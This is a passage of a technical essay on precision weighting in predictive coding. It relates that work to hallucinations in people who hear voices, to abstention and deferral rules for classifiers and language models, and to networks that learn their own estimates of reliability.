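| No diagnosis | 15 | 15 |

All four groups sometimes reported tones that were not there. People who heard voices in daily life reported these tones more often, whether or not they had a diagnosis (*P* = 0.00006). The groups detected tones at threshold about equally well. They differed only when there was no tone or when it was so quiet that they had a 25% chance of detecting it, the conditions in which an expectation should have the most influence.

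People who heard voices were also more confident about the absent tones, though the statistical evidence for this was weaker (*P* = 0.045). Brain scans suggested that participants were not simply guessing, because areas that respond to real tones were more active when people reported hearing a tone that was absent than when they correctly reported silence.

Powers and colleagues then fitted a model in which *ν* is the weight of the expectation relative to the evidence. The two have equal weight when *ν* is 1, and a higher value favours the expectation. If *ν* is the ratio of the two precisions, the gain is 1/(1 + *ν*). Suppose someone expects a tone with a probability of 0.8 and hears nothing, which counts as evidence of 0. If *ν* is 1, the gain is 0.5 and the estimated probability of a tone falls to 0.4. If *ν* is 3, the gain is 0.25 and the estimate falls only to 0.6, so the person would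 probably still report a tone.

The fitted *ν* was higher in people who heard voices, again regardless of diagnosis, and it predicted how confident they were that they had heard tones that were not played. People with a psychotic illness, whether or not they heard voices, were slower to recognise that the link between checkerboard and tone was becoming less stable.

The experiment is good evidence that expectations influence what people hear, but weaker evidence for a particular mechanism. The researchers estimated *ν* from the same responses it was meant to explain, so Bowman and colleagues' concern about adjustable weights applies here too. Other researchers have argued that psychosis involves weak priors. *Hallucination Proneness is Linked to Over-Reliance on Internal Priors for Noisy Speech* (2026) notes that, in some studies, people prone to hallucinations seem to generally expect to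 hear speech in noise, rather than respond more strongly to expectations the experimenter creates.

### Two ways to give an expectation too much weight

A high *ν* could mean that the brain gives too much weight to its expectation or too little to the evidence. *Active Inference and Auditory Hallucinations* (Benrimoh, Parr and colleagues, 2018) simulated an agent taking part in a conversation. The agent hallucinated when it expected a voice and treated its sensory data as imprecise. *Hallucinations both in and out of context* (Benrimoh, Parr and colleagues, 2019) gave the simulated agent false beliefs about the order of words in a song. These beliefs produced disordered hallucinations when sensory precision was low, but no hallucinations when the agent could use its senses normally.

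The two mistakes can produce the same wrong answer, but they have opposite effects on the uncertainty a system calculates. Suppose the true variance is 9 for the prior and 1 for the observation. The table applies the rule for two estimates to correct and incorrect beliefs about those variances.

| What the system believes | Gain | Calculated variance | Actual mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
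| Prior 9, observation 1 (correct) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Prior 1, observation 1 (prior overrated) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Prior 9, observation 9 (observation underrated) | 0.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |

A system that overrates its prior makes larger errors and calculates a lower variance than if it had judged both sources correctly. If it deferred whenever the calculated variance exceeded 2, it would never defer, although its actual error is above that threshold. A system that underrates the observation makes the same errors but would always defer. So a wrong estimate of reliability leads to confident failure when the system believes its sources are more precise than they are, but not in every case.

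The greater confidence of people who heard voices fits an overrated prior better than underrated evidence, if their confidence follows something like this calculated variance. Powers and colleagues did not test that assumption. They did measure how well participants' confidence distinguished correct answers from mistakes, and found no significant difference between the groups. A system could therefore be too confident about one kind of error even if its confidence was as informative as another system's across the whole task.

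### What the case for AI needs from the brain

The calculations in the table, the weighting rule and the method of learning a variance from past errors would still hold if neuroscientists abandoned predictive coding. They depend on assumptions about the signals, such as independent errors, and apply equally to a brain, a camera or a neural network, so engineers can use them without settling what parvalbumin cells do.

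Some other arguments do depend on the brain theory. One is that a network with separate prediction and error units, and a gain at every level, is likely to judge reliability well because the brain is built that way. Another is that simple learning rules that work in small simulations should also work in very large networks because the cortex uses them. The mixed results in mice make both arguments weak. Hallucinations are a useful comparison for AI errors, but similar behaviour would not show that the causes are the same.

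Even if predictive coding were fully confirmed, researchers would still have to test a trained language model to find out whether it estimates the reliability of its sources and whether it uses that estimate when deciding to answer.

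## From weighing evidence to abstaining and deferring

A language model could judge the reliability of every source correctly and still answer when it should have abstained or deferred. Precision weighting determines how much each source contributes to an estimate, but whether to act on that estimate also depends on how likely it is to be wrong, how much harm a mistake would do and who else could answer. The analogy between brains and AI systems tends to obscure the difference between weighting evidence and deciding whether to act on it.

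### Precision, confidence and calibration

Precision is a property of a signal or an estimate, whereas confidence in an answer also depends on the question. Suppose someone asks the driver whether the van is more than 24 metres past the bend. On the clear day, the driver's estimate was 24.8 metres with a variance of 0.8, so the answer is yes, with 81% confidence. In fog, the estimate was 21.2 metres with a variance of 3.2, so the answer is no, with 94% confidence. The estimate in fog has only a quarter of the precision, but it supports a more confident answer because it is further from 24 metres.

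Psychologists disagree about which of these quantities people report when they say how sure they are. *Modality independent or modality specific?* describes a family of models in which confidence depends on how far the evidence lies from the boundary between two answers. Some of these models also account for noise. *Metacognition in human decision-making* speculates that confidence is instead the precision of the evidence a person gathers during a single decision. Other researchers have suggested that confidence is a weighted average of precision and the probability of being correct. *Comparing Bayesian and non-Bayesian accounts of human confidence reports* tested a version of this idea and rejected it.

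A system deciding whether to answer needs to estimate the probability that its answer is correct. *Self-motion perception and sequential decision-making* describes this kind of confidence as a substitute for feedback, because it lets a person choose the next step before finding out whether the last one was right.

Calibration is a property of many answers together. If a system is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 answers it gives with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. Calibration is useful for deciding when to abstain, but it is not sufficient. A system that gets 60% of questions right and reports a confidence of 0.6 on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help in choosing which questions to skip.

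Active inference, which extends predictive coding to action, has a separate precision for decisions. An agent chooses actions that it expects to lead to the observations it prefers. According to *Partner-Specific Affective Precision in Social Active Inference* (2026), "policy precision" controls how sharply the agent commits to the plans it has inferred. Suppose two possible answers have scores of 1 and 0, and the agent chooses each with a probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of its score times the policy precision. With a policy precision of 4, it gives the better answer 98% of the time. With a policy precision of 1, it does so 73% of the time, and at zero it picks at random. Lowering policy precision makes the agent's choices more random, but however low it goes, the agent can't abstain unless abstaining is one of the available actions and has its own score.

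### The price of not answering

C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier should abstain in 1970. Let a wrong answer cost 1, a correct answer cost nothing and abstaining cost *c*. If the system's confidence is *p*, the expected cost of answering is 1 − *p*. Answering is therefore worthwhile when 1 − *p* is no more than *c*, or

answer if *p* ≥ 1 − *c*.

If the penalty for abstaining, *c*, is 0.2 and the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, the system should answer when its confidence is at least 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the exact probability often doesn't matter. Here, for example, confidences of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. With only two possible answers, a system should never abstain if *c* is above 0.5, because the more likely answer is right at least half the time.

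The value of *c* is the penalty for abstaining divided by the penalty for a mistake. If the penalties are 5 and 10, then *c* is 0.5 and the system can answer when it has an even chance of being right. If the penalty for a mistake rises to 1,000, then *c* is 0.005 and the system needs a confidence of 99.5%. These penalties depend on the value of each outcome, which no estimate of precision can provide. Ransom and colleagues argued that value must also be part of the calculation for attention.

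Deferring differs from abstaining because the helper can also be wrong. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) derives the best rule for passing a question from one model to another: defer when the expected reduction in error is greater than the cost of calling the second model. If the helper is correct with probability *h* and asking costs *k*, deferring has an expected cost of (1 − *h*) + *k*. This is less than the cost of answering, 1 − *p*, when

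*p* < *h* − *k*.

With a helper who is right 90% of the time and a cost of 0.1 for asking, the threshold for deferring is 0.8. This matches the abstention threshold for *c* = 0.2 because deferring has the same expected cost, 0.1 for the helper's mistakes plus 0.1 for asking. A system that can answer, abstain or defer should calculate the expected cost of each and choose the lowest.

Now suppose the system reports a confidence of 0.95 on each of 100 questions but gets only 60 right. Since 0.95 is above the threshold of 0.8, it answers them all. Its reported confidence implies 5 mistakes, but it makes 40. Deferring would have led to 10 mistakes, and asking for help counts as another 10, for a total of 20. Based on the reported confidence, answering should have been better than deferring by the equivalent of 15 mistakes, but it was worse by 20.

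The table applies the same rule to other mismatches between confidence and accuracy. The helper is right 90% of the time in every row, and all costs are per question.

| Confidence | Actual accuracy | Decision | Cost | Lowest possible cost | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | Answer | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.85 | Answer | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | Answer | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
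| 0.70 | 0.95 | Defer | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

Overconfidence does no harm in the second row, because the system would have answered even if it had known its true accuracy. Underconfidence does harm in the last row, where the system asks for help it doesn't need. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that Chow's rule is optimal only when the probabilities are known exactly, which is impossible in practice. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) adds that these probabilities are especially difficult to estimate with deep networks. The table suggests that the rule can still work when the estimates are moderately wrong, provided the system's confidence falls on the correct side of the threshold.

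### When two good sources disagree

Two sources estimate the distance to an object, one at 20 metres and the other at 26, each with a variance of 1. The rule for two estimates gives a combined estimate of 23 metres with a variance of 0.5. It would give the same result if both sources had estimated 23 metres. A system that defers when the variance is high would treat the two cases alike, although in the first case each source's estimate differs from the combined estimate by 3 metres.

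As with the van that seemed to be 60 metres away, the size of the gap doesn't affect the posterior variance, but it does affect how probable the data are. The difference between two independent readings of the same distance has a variance of 2, so a gap of at least 6 metres should occur only about once in 45,000 pairs. The rule discards this information when it rescales the posterior so that the probabilities add up to one.

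A predictive coding network still has a trace of the conflict. When it settles on 23, the pulls from the two errors of 3 metres cancel, but both errors remain. The energy is 9, instead of the 0 it would be if the sources had agreed. Granier and colleagues' second-order errors would also respond. But some part of the system has to detect these signals and treat them as evidence that an assumption has failed.

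One such assumption is that both sources measure the same thing. *Cortical Hierarchies Perform Bayesian Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception* gives the example of a pedestrian who hears a loud engine while looking at a car across the street. The pedestrian should combine the sound with the sight of the car only if that car is making the sound. If the sound comes from another car approaching out of view, combining them could be dangerous.

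Liu, Huang and Zeng (2026), in *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration*, explain how an observer can work out whether two signals share a cause. Let *π* be the prior probability that they do. Let *L*₁ be the probability of the two readings if they share a cause and *L*₂ their probability if they don't. The posterior probability of a common cause is then

*πL*₁ / (*πL*₁ + (1 − *π*)*L*₂).

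Suppose the two distance readings are as likely as not to have a common cause, and that objects could be anywhere along a 50-metre stretch. As the gap between the readings grows, the probability of a common cause falls quickly, but the variance from plain weighting stays the same.

| Gap between readings | Variance from plain weighting | Probability of a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 0 metres | 0.5 | 93% |
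| 2 metres | 0.5 | 84% |
| 3 metres | 0.5 | 60% |
| 4 metres | 0.5 | 21% |
| 6 metres | 0.5 | 0.2% |

The observer can then mix the combined and separate estimates according to this probability. If the readings are 20 and 23, the combined estimate is 21.5. The estimate for the first object is 0.6 × 21.5 + 0.4 × 20, or 20.9 metres. The second reading still affects this estimate, but less than under plain weighting.

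People seem to do something similar. In *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007) presented 19 people with flashes and tones from five positions, sometimes together and sometimes alone, and asked them to report where each came from. When a flash and a tone were near each other, people perceived the tone as closer to the flash than it was. This effect weakened as the distance between them grew, which a model that always combines the signals cannot explain.

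Körding and colleagues scored models by the logarithm of the probability that each gave to a person's responses. On average, a model that always combined the signals scored 311 lower than the model that inferred whether the signals had a common cause, while one that never combined them scored only 25 lower. The best-fitting prior probability of a common cause was 28%, so these observers usually kept the signals separate. Ernst and Banks used conflicts small enough that nobody noticed them, which is probably why plain weighting worked so well in their experiment.

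Inferring a common cause also requires assumptions. If the prior probability of a common cause is raised from 50% to 90%, its probability given a 4-metre gap rises from 21% to 70%. The inference also doesn't identify which source to believe. If two equally credible documents give a distance as 20 and 26 metres, and one of them is right, confidence in either answer is about 0.5. With the helper from the earlier example, the system should then defer.

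Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, found that an abstention system for language models failed on this kind of conflict. Predictive processing, a broader name for theories of the mind based on predictive coding, partly inspired the design. A gate averaged three measures of an answer's support with equal weight: how often three sampled answers agreed, how stable the answer was when the question was reworded, and how many of the answer's content words appeared in the supplied text. It blocked the answer if 1 minus this average, the "support deficit", exceeded 0.55.

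Hintsanen tested the gate on three older OpenAI models with 50 questions, ten of which came with two contradictory sources. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the gate let through answers to seven of those ten, when the models should have abstained. The models had picked one source and repeated its answer consistently, and the words of that answer appeared in the text. Even Hintsanen's lowest reported values for the three measures would give a deficit of only about 0.54.

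Simply instructing these two models to abstain when the evidence was insufficient made them abstain on all ten conflicts, but each also refused one of the ten answerable questions. The samples are small, but the gate's failure is easy to understand because none of the three measures reflects whether the sources agree. Better weights might not fix this. Hintsanen recommends adding a separate check for contradictions.

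### When every source is poor, or the helper is

Suppose instead that the sources reporting 20 and 26 each have a variance of 100. The estimate is still 23 and the gain still 0.5, but the variance of the estimate is now 50. If an answer counts as correct when it is within 2 metres of the truth, confidence falls from over 99% with the good sources to 22% with the poor ones. The deferral rule handles this case, provided the system passes on the variance along with the estimate. The gain would not help, because it is the same in both cases.

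*A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* (Wen, 2025) draws an analogy between precision and attention in language models. A language model's attention weights determine how much each part of the text contributes to the next step of processing. The difficulty for the analogy is that, in the standard design, these weights are shares of a fixed total, so two useless documents could receive the same weights as two excellent ones. The model would need some other signal to detect that both are poor.

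Deferring can also fail because the expert is unreliable on the particular input. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) proves that the best rule compares the system's confidence with each expert's accuracy on that input. An expert's average accuracy can be a bad guide to this. Suppose the system has a 60% chance of being right about a trick question, and the expert is right 90% of the time overall but only 50% of the time on questions like this one. Answering has an expected loss of 0.4, while deferring has an expected loss of 0.6, made up of 0.5 for the expert's mistakes and a penalty of 0.1 for asking. A rule that used the expert's average accuracy would defer and do worse.

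If the helper makes exactly the same mistakes as the system, deferring never helps and always costs *k*. Two language models trained on similar text could easily share a popular misconception, and the second model's agreement would then look like confirmation. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that models can reproduce familiar human misconceptions and that a confident response can be false. The same problem applies to search engines and other tools. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey of uncertainty in language models, found that most methods use uncertainty to decide whether to call a tool but do not handle errors in what the tool returns.

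Whether a system should defer also depends on the source of its uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the world, such as the outcome of a fair coin toss, and epistemic uncertainty comes from the system's own lack of knowledge. An expert can reduce epistemic uncertainty but can't predict the coin toss any better than the system can. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) therefore recommends ranking cases by uncertainty that favours the expert, because deferring helps only where the expert does better than the model. Low precision can come from either kind of uncertainty, so it is not enough on its own to decide whether to defer.

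### Existing proposals for AI safety

Several researchers have used predictive processing or active inference in proposals for safer AI, though mostly to address an AI system's motivations. Ratoff (2021), in *Can the predictive processing model of the mind ameliorate the value-alignment problem?*, argues that future general AI is likely to have a predictive processing architecture, and that such systems would come to share human moral motivations whatever motivations they started with.

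Beren Millidge, who led the predictive coding review cited earlier, takes the argument to be that a system that learns to predict human behaviour, most of which is moral, would also behave morally. He agrees that such a system would probably be safe. But it would act like an average human, so nobody would have much reason to build it.

Millidge also objects that predictive processing describes a method of reducing errors without specifying which two things the errors are between. A system that reduces errors between predicted and actual sensations imitates its data, while one that reduces errors between the present state of the world and a desired one can pursue any goal. This objection seems right, and it applies to precision too. Precision controls how strongly an error affects a system, so it would help a system with harmful goals as much as one with good ones.

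*On the possibility of deep alignment* (2025) also draws on the free-energy tradition and addresses motivation. It argues that an AI system's hardware affects whether it can be a moral agent, and therefore whether its values can align with human ones.

Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025) give precision a larger role in *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, a proposal based on Buddhist thought. Their model has three levels, for perception, attention and awareness of attention, and each of the upper two adjusts the precision of observations at the level below. They suggest that this could help a system notice harmful subgoals before acting on them, and that loosening rigid priors could stop it from fixating on one objective. In their experiment, GPT-4o scored better on a safety benchmark when prompted to reflect on contemplative principles, but this gives no evidence about the precision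 mechanism, which the experiment did not test.

Walters, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI*, tested a system that hands over control. They simulated 24 vehicles on a highway, 12 of which normally drove aggressively, and assigned "gatekeepers" to some or all of these 12. The gatekeepers regularly simulated 128 possible futures and switched a vehicle to defensive driving when the predicted risk crossed a threshold. With gatekeepers on all 12, the vehicles crashed far less than with aggressive driving alone, and for about the first half of the simulation, crashes were close to the level with purely defensive driving.

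The full risk measure includes a term for uncertainty, but Walters and colleagues dropped it because the gatekeepers could observe the simulated world completely. The simplified measure was expected loss, summed over time with less weight on later steps. The experiment therefore supports acting on a risk threshold, but it did not test whether a system can recognise its own uncertainty.

Wen's proposal comes closest to using precision for deference. It describes a hierarchy of language-model agents in which each agent sends preferences to those below it, with human values at the top. The precision of a preference represents the higher agent's confidence in it. The lower agent treats a high-precision preference as a firm command but has more freedom to respond to new evidence when precision is low. Wen presents this as a conceptual framework and has not tested it.

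In this design, an agent yields more to a superior that is more confident. The deferral rule instead compares the agent's own confidence with the superior's actual accuracy. The two could give very different results if a superior were confident but wrong, because the agent would find that superior's mistaken preferences the hardest to resist.

In robotics, *Towards hybrid primary intersubjectivity* (2020) similarly explains that an agent with a strong belief tends to act on its own intention, while one with a weak belief readily changes its intention to suit its surroundings. This resembles deference, but the second agent would adapt to a mistaken person as readily as to a well-informed one.

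No published proposal seems to make precision weighting itself the way an AI system decides when to defer, but other work addresses parts of the problem. Achyuthan and Das (2026), in *Hierarchical Predictive Processing for Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Transformers*, used learned precisions to weight the errors in predicting images from text and text from images. They reported 48.6% better calibration on a standard set of questions about images. Better calibration would make a deferral rule more accurate, but a system still needs the rule. Another approach bases deference on an AI system's uncertainty about human preferences, although *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that this too requires calibrated uncertainty.

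### The argument in five premises

The case for such a proposal rests on five premises:

1. Weighting signals by their reliability is the right way to combine them.
2. Networks can learn estimates of reliability that change with context.
3. Trained models weight their sources according to reliability.
4. Models use these estimates to decide when to abstain or defer.
5. The estimates remain informative in the cases where the model is wrong.

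The first premise follows from probability theory if the errors are Gaussian and independent, the precisions are correct and the sources share a cause. No experiment on brains or language models could refute it, but the conflict between 20 and 26 metres shows how much the premise depends on those conditions. In practice, it has to include a way to check them.

The other four are empirical. The second is about what is possible, so one working network is enough to establish it in principle. Granier and colleagues' simulations provide some evidence, though from small networks and simple data. It is harder to establish whether the method works at a useful scale.

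Researchers can test the third premise by changing how reliable a source is and measuring whether a model's reliance on it changes to match. The fourth needs a different test, because even if a model abstains more often when its confidence is low, difficult questions could be causing both the low confidence and the abstention. Altering the confidence estimate directly and seeing whether the decision changes would provide stronger evidence.

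Evidence for the third premise isn't evidence for the fourth. A language model might weight documents correctly without calculating a variance, as Ernst and Banks pointed out for the brain and its senses. A model could also weight its sources badly but learn from a separate signal when to abstain. If a developer only wants a model to defer at the right times, the model's confidence could come from any source, as long as it is informative and the model acts on it. All five premises are necessary only if precision weighting is meant to explain how the model does this.

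The fifth premise is the most demanding because a system can violate it and still be well calibrated on average. Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions, each with a confidence of 0.95. It gets 890 of 900 ordinary questions right, but only 60 of 100 questions that involve a common misconception. That makes 950 right answers, so its overall calibration is perfect. Deferring the 100 misconception questions to a helper who is right on 90% of them would halve the loss on them from 40 to 20, but the system's confidence is the same for every question, so it can't be used to identify them.

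## Networks built with learned precision

Small simulations by Granier and colleagues gave some support to the second premise, that networks can learn estimates of reliability that change with context. A larger network has to learn these estimates while also learning its task. Most predictive coding networks avoid this problem by fixing every precision at 1.

### Training with every precision set to one

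*Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* (Qi, Forasassi and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a network learns to classify images. First, the image passes forward through the layers, and each layer's activity is set equal to its prediction. The training program then fixes the output to the correct label, and the activities in between adjust step by step to reduce the energy. Finally, the activities stay fixed while the connections change to reduce the remaining errors.

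Suppose a network has one input, one hidden unit and one output, joined by two connections of strength 1. The input is 1, so the forward pass gives 1 at both the hidden unit and the output. If the correct output is 3, the hidden unit settles at 2, halfway between the 1 predicted from the input and the 3 needed to produce the correct output. This leaves an error of 1 at the hidden unit and 1 at the output. With a learning rate of 0.1, the connection strengths increase to 1.1 and 1.2, and the next prediction is 1.32.

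In this design, predictions run from the image towards the label. *A Control-Theoretic Approximation to Predictive Coding Dynamics* (2026) uses the same direction because it is more familiar in deep learning, but notes that much of the predictive coding literature uses the opposite one. The direction matters for abstention because a network classifying a new image has no label to compare with its output. The forward pass makes every activity equal to its prediction, so every error is zero whether the answer is right or wrong. A network that predicts the image from a possible cause would still have errors, which could serve as a warning.

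Fixing every precision at 1 simplifies training and removes the risk that a precision will grow out of control. The simplified networks also achieve good accuracy, the usual measure of performance, as long as they have few layers. In Qi and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a five-layer predictive coding network reached 88.0%, close to the 89.4% from backpropagation, the standard training method. With ten layers, predictive coding fell to 72.8% while backpropagation rose to 92.2%.

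### Precision as a training schedule

Qi and colleagues traced the loss of accuracy to an imbalance in energy between layers. Layers near the label had several orders of magnitude more energy than layers near the image, so the layers near the image received too little error to learn from.

Small steps contribute to the problem. Many of the best earlier results came from networks whose activities moved by only 0.05 times the slope of the energy at each step. If the connections have strength 1, an output error of 1 first moves the neighbouring layer by 0.05, the next layer by 0.0025 and the one after that by 0.000125.

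Qi and colleagues corrected this with precisions that change over time. In "spiking precision", a layer's precision jumps to 20 at the step when the error first reaches it, then returns to 1. Since 20 × 0.05 is 1, the error passes on at full strength. In "decaying precision", each layer's precision starts high when the error arrives, then falls exponentially. A third method, "forward updates", adjusts the connections by comparing the settled activities with the predictions from the original forward pass. The table gives the percentage of test images that each method classified correctly. Tiny ImageNet is a harder set with 200 classes.

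| Training method | CIFAR-10, 10 layers | Tiny ImageNet, 15 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 92.2 | 44.5 |
| Predictive coding, all precisions 1 | 72.8 | 23.0 |
| Spiking precision alone | 78.1 | 18.4 |
| Decaying precision alone | 84.9 | 27.3 |
| Forward updates alone | 87.3 | 31.6 |
| Spiking precision and forward updates | 92.1 | 42.5 |

Spiking precision worked well when combined with forward updates, but on its own it made the deeper network worse. More importantly for deference, the researchers set these precisions by hand, using only the layer's position and the time step. The precisions help the network learn, but they carry no information about how reliable an image is, because a sharp photograph and a blurred one get the same schedule.

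### Early attempts to learn precision

In *Predictive Coding, Precision and Natural Gradients*, Ofner, Ratul and colleagues (2021) built an early network that learned its precisions. They were interested in a link with natural gradient descent, a training method that adjusts the size of each step according to how sharply the data constrain a parameter. Precision adjusts step sizes in this way in a simple predictive coding network, so learning it could make training faster and more stable.

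The researchers first checked whether the network could recover a known amount of noise. It received inputs with mean zero and variance 10, and it inferred the variance correctly even when they randomly disabled 30% of the units that made its predictions. In another test, the learned variance was about 2 when only the input was noisy and about 4 when the target was noisy too. A single precision for the error therefore combined both sources of noise and could not be used to tell them apart.

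Ofner and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that makes joint learning difficult. The estimated precision depends on how fast the connections are changing, and in turn sets how fast they change. Their network classified handwritten digits with 90% to 93% accuracy, which was modest even then. *PredProp*, a later method by Ofner and Stober (2023), returns to a constant precision for prediction errors and instead uses the variability of the training signals to scale the network's updates.

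### The hierarchical Gaussian filter

Baskakovs and colleagues returned to the problem in May 2026 by connecting many hierarchical Gaussian filters into a layered network. The hierarchical Gaussian filter is a model from psychology that describes how people learn about a changing world, and Powers and colleagues used it to study hallucinations. The filter tracks hidden quantities that drift over time, keeping a best estimate and a precision for each.

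Before each new observation, a unit lowers its precision to allow for drift. If its old precision is *π* and the expected variance of the drift is *d*, the predicted precision is

1 / (1/*π* + *d*).

Suppose the unit's old precision is 1 and *d* is 1. The variance grows from 1 to 2, so the predicted precision is 0.5. The unit then receives an error from the level it predicts, where the predicted precision is 2. If the connection has a strength of 1 and the unit responds linearly, its new precision is 0.5 + 2 = 2.5, and the gain is 2/2.5, or 0.8. An error of 3 moves the estimate by 2.4.

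These are the same sums as in the rule for two estimates, and the network can do them in one step. A standard predictive coding network has to adjust its activities repeatedly, 20 times per image in the researchers' comparison. The one-step update took 1.2 to 3.4 milliseconds per image, compared with 5.5 to 17.1 for standard predictive coding and less than 1 for backpropagation.

In the example, the new precision would be 2.5 even if the error were 300. This is a property of what the researchers call value coupling, in which one unit predicts the value of another. Precision builds up from the network's structure and the precision of its neighbours, without regard to how accurate the predictions turn out to be. (This holds for the kind of unit they used, whose response is made up of straight lines.)

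Volatility coupling makes precision depend on the error. A second unit estimates how fast the first quantity is changing, called its volatility, and sets *d* accordingly. When errors are larger than expected, estimated volatility rises and precision falls. If such an error raises *d* from 1 to 7.4, the predicted variance becomes 8.4, the predicted precision falls to about 0.12, and the gain rises from 0.8 to 0.94. The network then gives new evidence more weight relative to its previous estimate.

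That is the right response if the world has changed, but not if the observation was bad. A driver who finds the van in an unexpected place should trust memory less if vans on that road often move, and trust eyesight less if there is fog. The margin of error should widen in both cases, but the gain should rise in the first and fall in the second.

Baskakovs and colleagues compared their network with backpropagation and standard predictive coding on FashionMNIST, which has 60,000 small pictures of clothing for training and 10,000 for testing. The table shows test accuracy as a percentage, averaged over three runs.

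| Hidden layers | Units per layer | Backpropagation | Standard predictive coding | Gaussian filter network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 86.3 | 85.7 | 88.0 |
| 2 | 64 | 87.8 | 87.1 | 88.5 |
| 2 | 128 | 89.0 | 88.4 | 89.2 |
| 8 | 32 | 87.4 | 59.3 | 86.4 |
| 8 | 64 | 88.2 | 71.6 | 87.3 |
| 8 | 128 | 88.8 | 78.1 | 87.3 |

With two hidden layers, the filter network was the most accurate method. With eight, it was 1 to 1.5 percentage points less accurate than backpropagation but far more accurate than standard predictive coding. The researchers chose each method's learning rate by its accuracy on the test images, so all the figures are somewhat inflated. The filter network also learned faster when trained on one image at a time, and recovered faster when the researchers repeatedly shuffled the labels of half the classes.

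However, volatility coupling was switched off for the main benchmark. Precisions still passed between layers and scaled the changes to the connections, but large errors could not lower the precisions. The accuracy figures are therefore good evidence for the one-step update, but they provide no evidence that the network can learn when its predictions are unreliable.

In a separate experiment, Baskakovs and colleagues switched on volatility coupling in small networks that had to separate two classes of points arranged in a four-armed spiral. They compared these with networks without it, whose precision was fixed. With six layers, both versions solved the task in fewer than 20 passes through the data, but the fixed-precision networks did better, as they also did with 16 layers. In the networks that learned volatility, expected precision rose by several orders of magnitude, most of all in the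 deepest layer. The error signals became steadier, but the changes to the connections did not. A learning rule designed to limit the growing gap between layers solved only part of the problem. Baskakovs and colleagues call the role of precision learning their most substantial open question.

### When one level takes all the error

Bindra and Panwar's November 2026 analysis helps explain why learned precision can become so uneven. As described earlier, precision can grow without limit, and one level can end up with nearly all the error energy. They also worked out which level.

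In the small network with one hidden unit, if the connection from the hidden unit to the output has a strength of 2 and both precisions are 1, the hidden unit settles where its own error is twice the output's, and so has four times the energy. Re-estimating each precision from its squared error and letting the network settle again raises the energy ratio to 16 to 1, and repeating this raises it to 256 to 1. With a connection strength of 0.5, the output would end up with all the error instead.

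In the simplest case that Bindra and Panwar analyse, the level with the largest initial share of the error energy, adjusted for its number of units, always wins. The level with the largest initial share also won in all 60 random networks they tested with more complicated errors. In some cases, the winning level could not learn because almost no activity reached it from below. Which level wins does not depend on which signal is noisier, so a low precision in such a network may reflect the network's starting point more than the reliability of a source.

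Bindra and Panwar had more success when they set the precisions by hand to control where learning took place. They trained networks on the digits 0 to 4, then trained them to give the same five labels to the digits 5 to 9. Backpropagation through all the layers reduced accuracy on the old digits by 23.8 percentage points. Predictive coding with a precision of 1 in the first layer and 500 in the others reduced it by only 0.45 points, because almost all the change took place in the first layer. Backpropagation restricted to the first layer did nearly as well, with a loss of 0.70 points, so the benefit came from limiting which layer could change. Predictive coding and first-layer backpropagation both learned the new digits less well than backpropagation through the whole network.

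### Networks that output a mean and a variance

Ordinary deep learning has a more direct way to learn precision, which dates back to at least 1994. The network has two outputs for each prediction, a mean and a variance. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, applied it to images, for example to estimate the distance to each point in a scene. For an error *e* and a predicted variance *s*, the network minimises

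½ *e*²/*s* + ½ log *s*.

This is the energy of a single predictive coding error with precision 1/*s*. Kendall and Gal point out that learning the variance makes training less sensitive to wrong labels. If the network learns to predict a high variance for mislabeled examples, their errors count less.

They treat this variance as aleatoric uncertainty and distinguish it from epistemic uncertainty, which arises when a network has seen too little data. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, they ran the network several times with different units switched off at random and measured how much its answers varied. In one case where the network missed a footpath, its epistemic uncertainty was high but its aleatoric uncertainty was not, so the learned variance alone would not have revealed the problem.

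### How a network excuses hard examples

The same ability to discount errors can stop the network from learning. Suppose a network makes an error of 4 on a difficult example. With a variance of 1, the example contributes 8 to the loss. Raising the variance to 16 reduces this to about 1.9 without improving the prediction.

Raising the predicted variance also weakens the pressure to improve the prediction. The pull on the predicted mean is the error divided by the variance, so for an error of 4, raising the variance from 1 to 16 cuts the pull from 4 to 0.25. An easy example with an error of 0.1 and a matching variance of 0.01 has a pull of 10, so the network keeps refining predictions that are already accurate. The easy example has 40 times the pull of the hard one, whereas under plain squared error it would have one-fortieth.

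*On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer et al., 2022) showed that learning to predict variance can hinder a network's fit, using a sine curve with very little noise. A network trained on squared error fitted the curve in 100,000 updates. A network that also predicted its variance had not fitted it after 10 million. It began with roughly the best straight line and a variance large enough to cover the errors. When it started to fit one part of the curve, the variance there shrank and that part dominated the training, while the network continued to model the rest of the curve as noise.

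In a task about predicting how an object slides when pushed, the network ignored the examples that mattered most because they contained the physical interactions. The high variance it predicted for them accurately reflected its errors but wrongly implied that those errors were unavoidable. A system that defers when its predicted variance is high could therefore ask for help on the cases it gets wrong and still waste the helper's time, because it could have learned to handle those cases itself.

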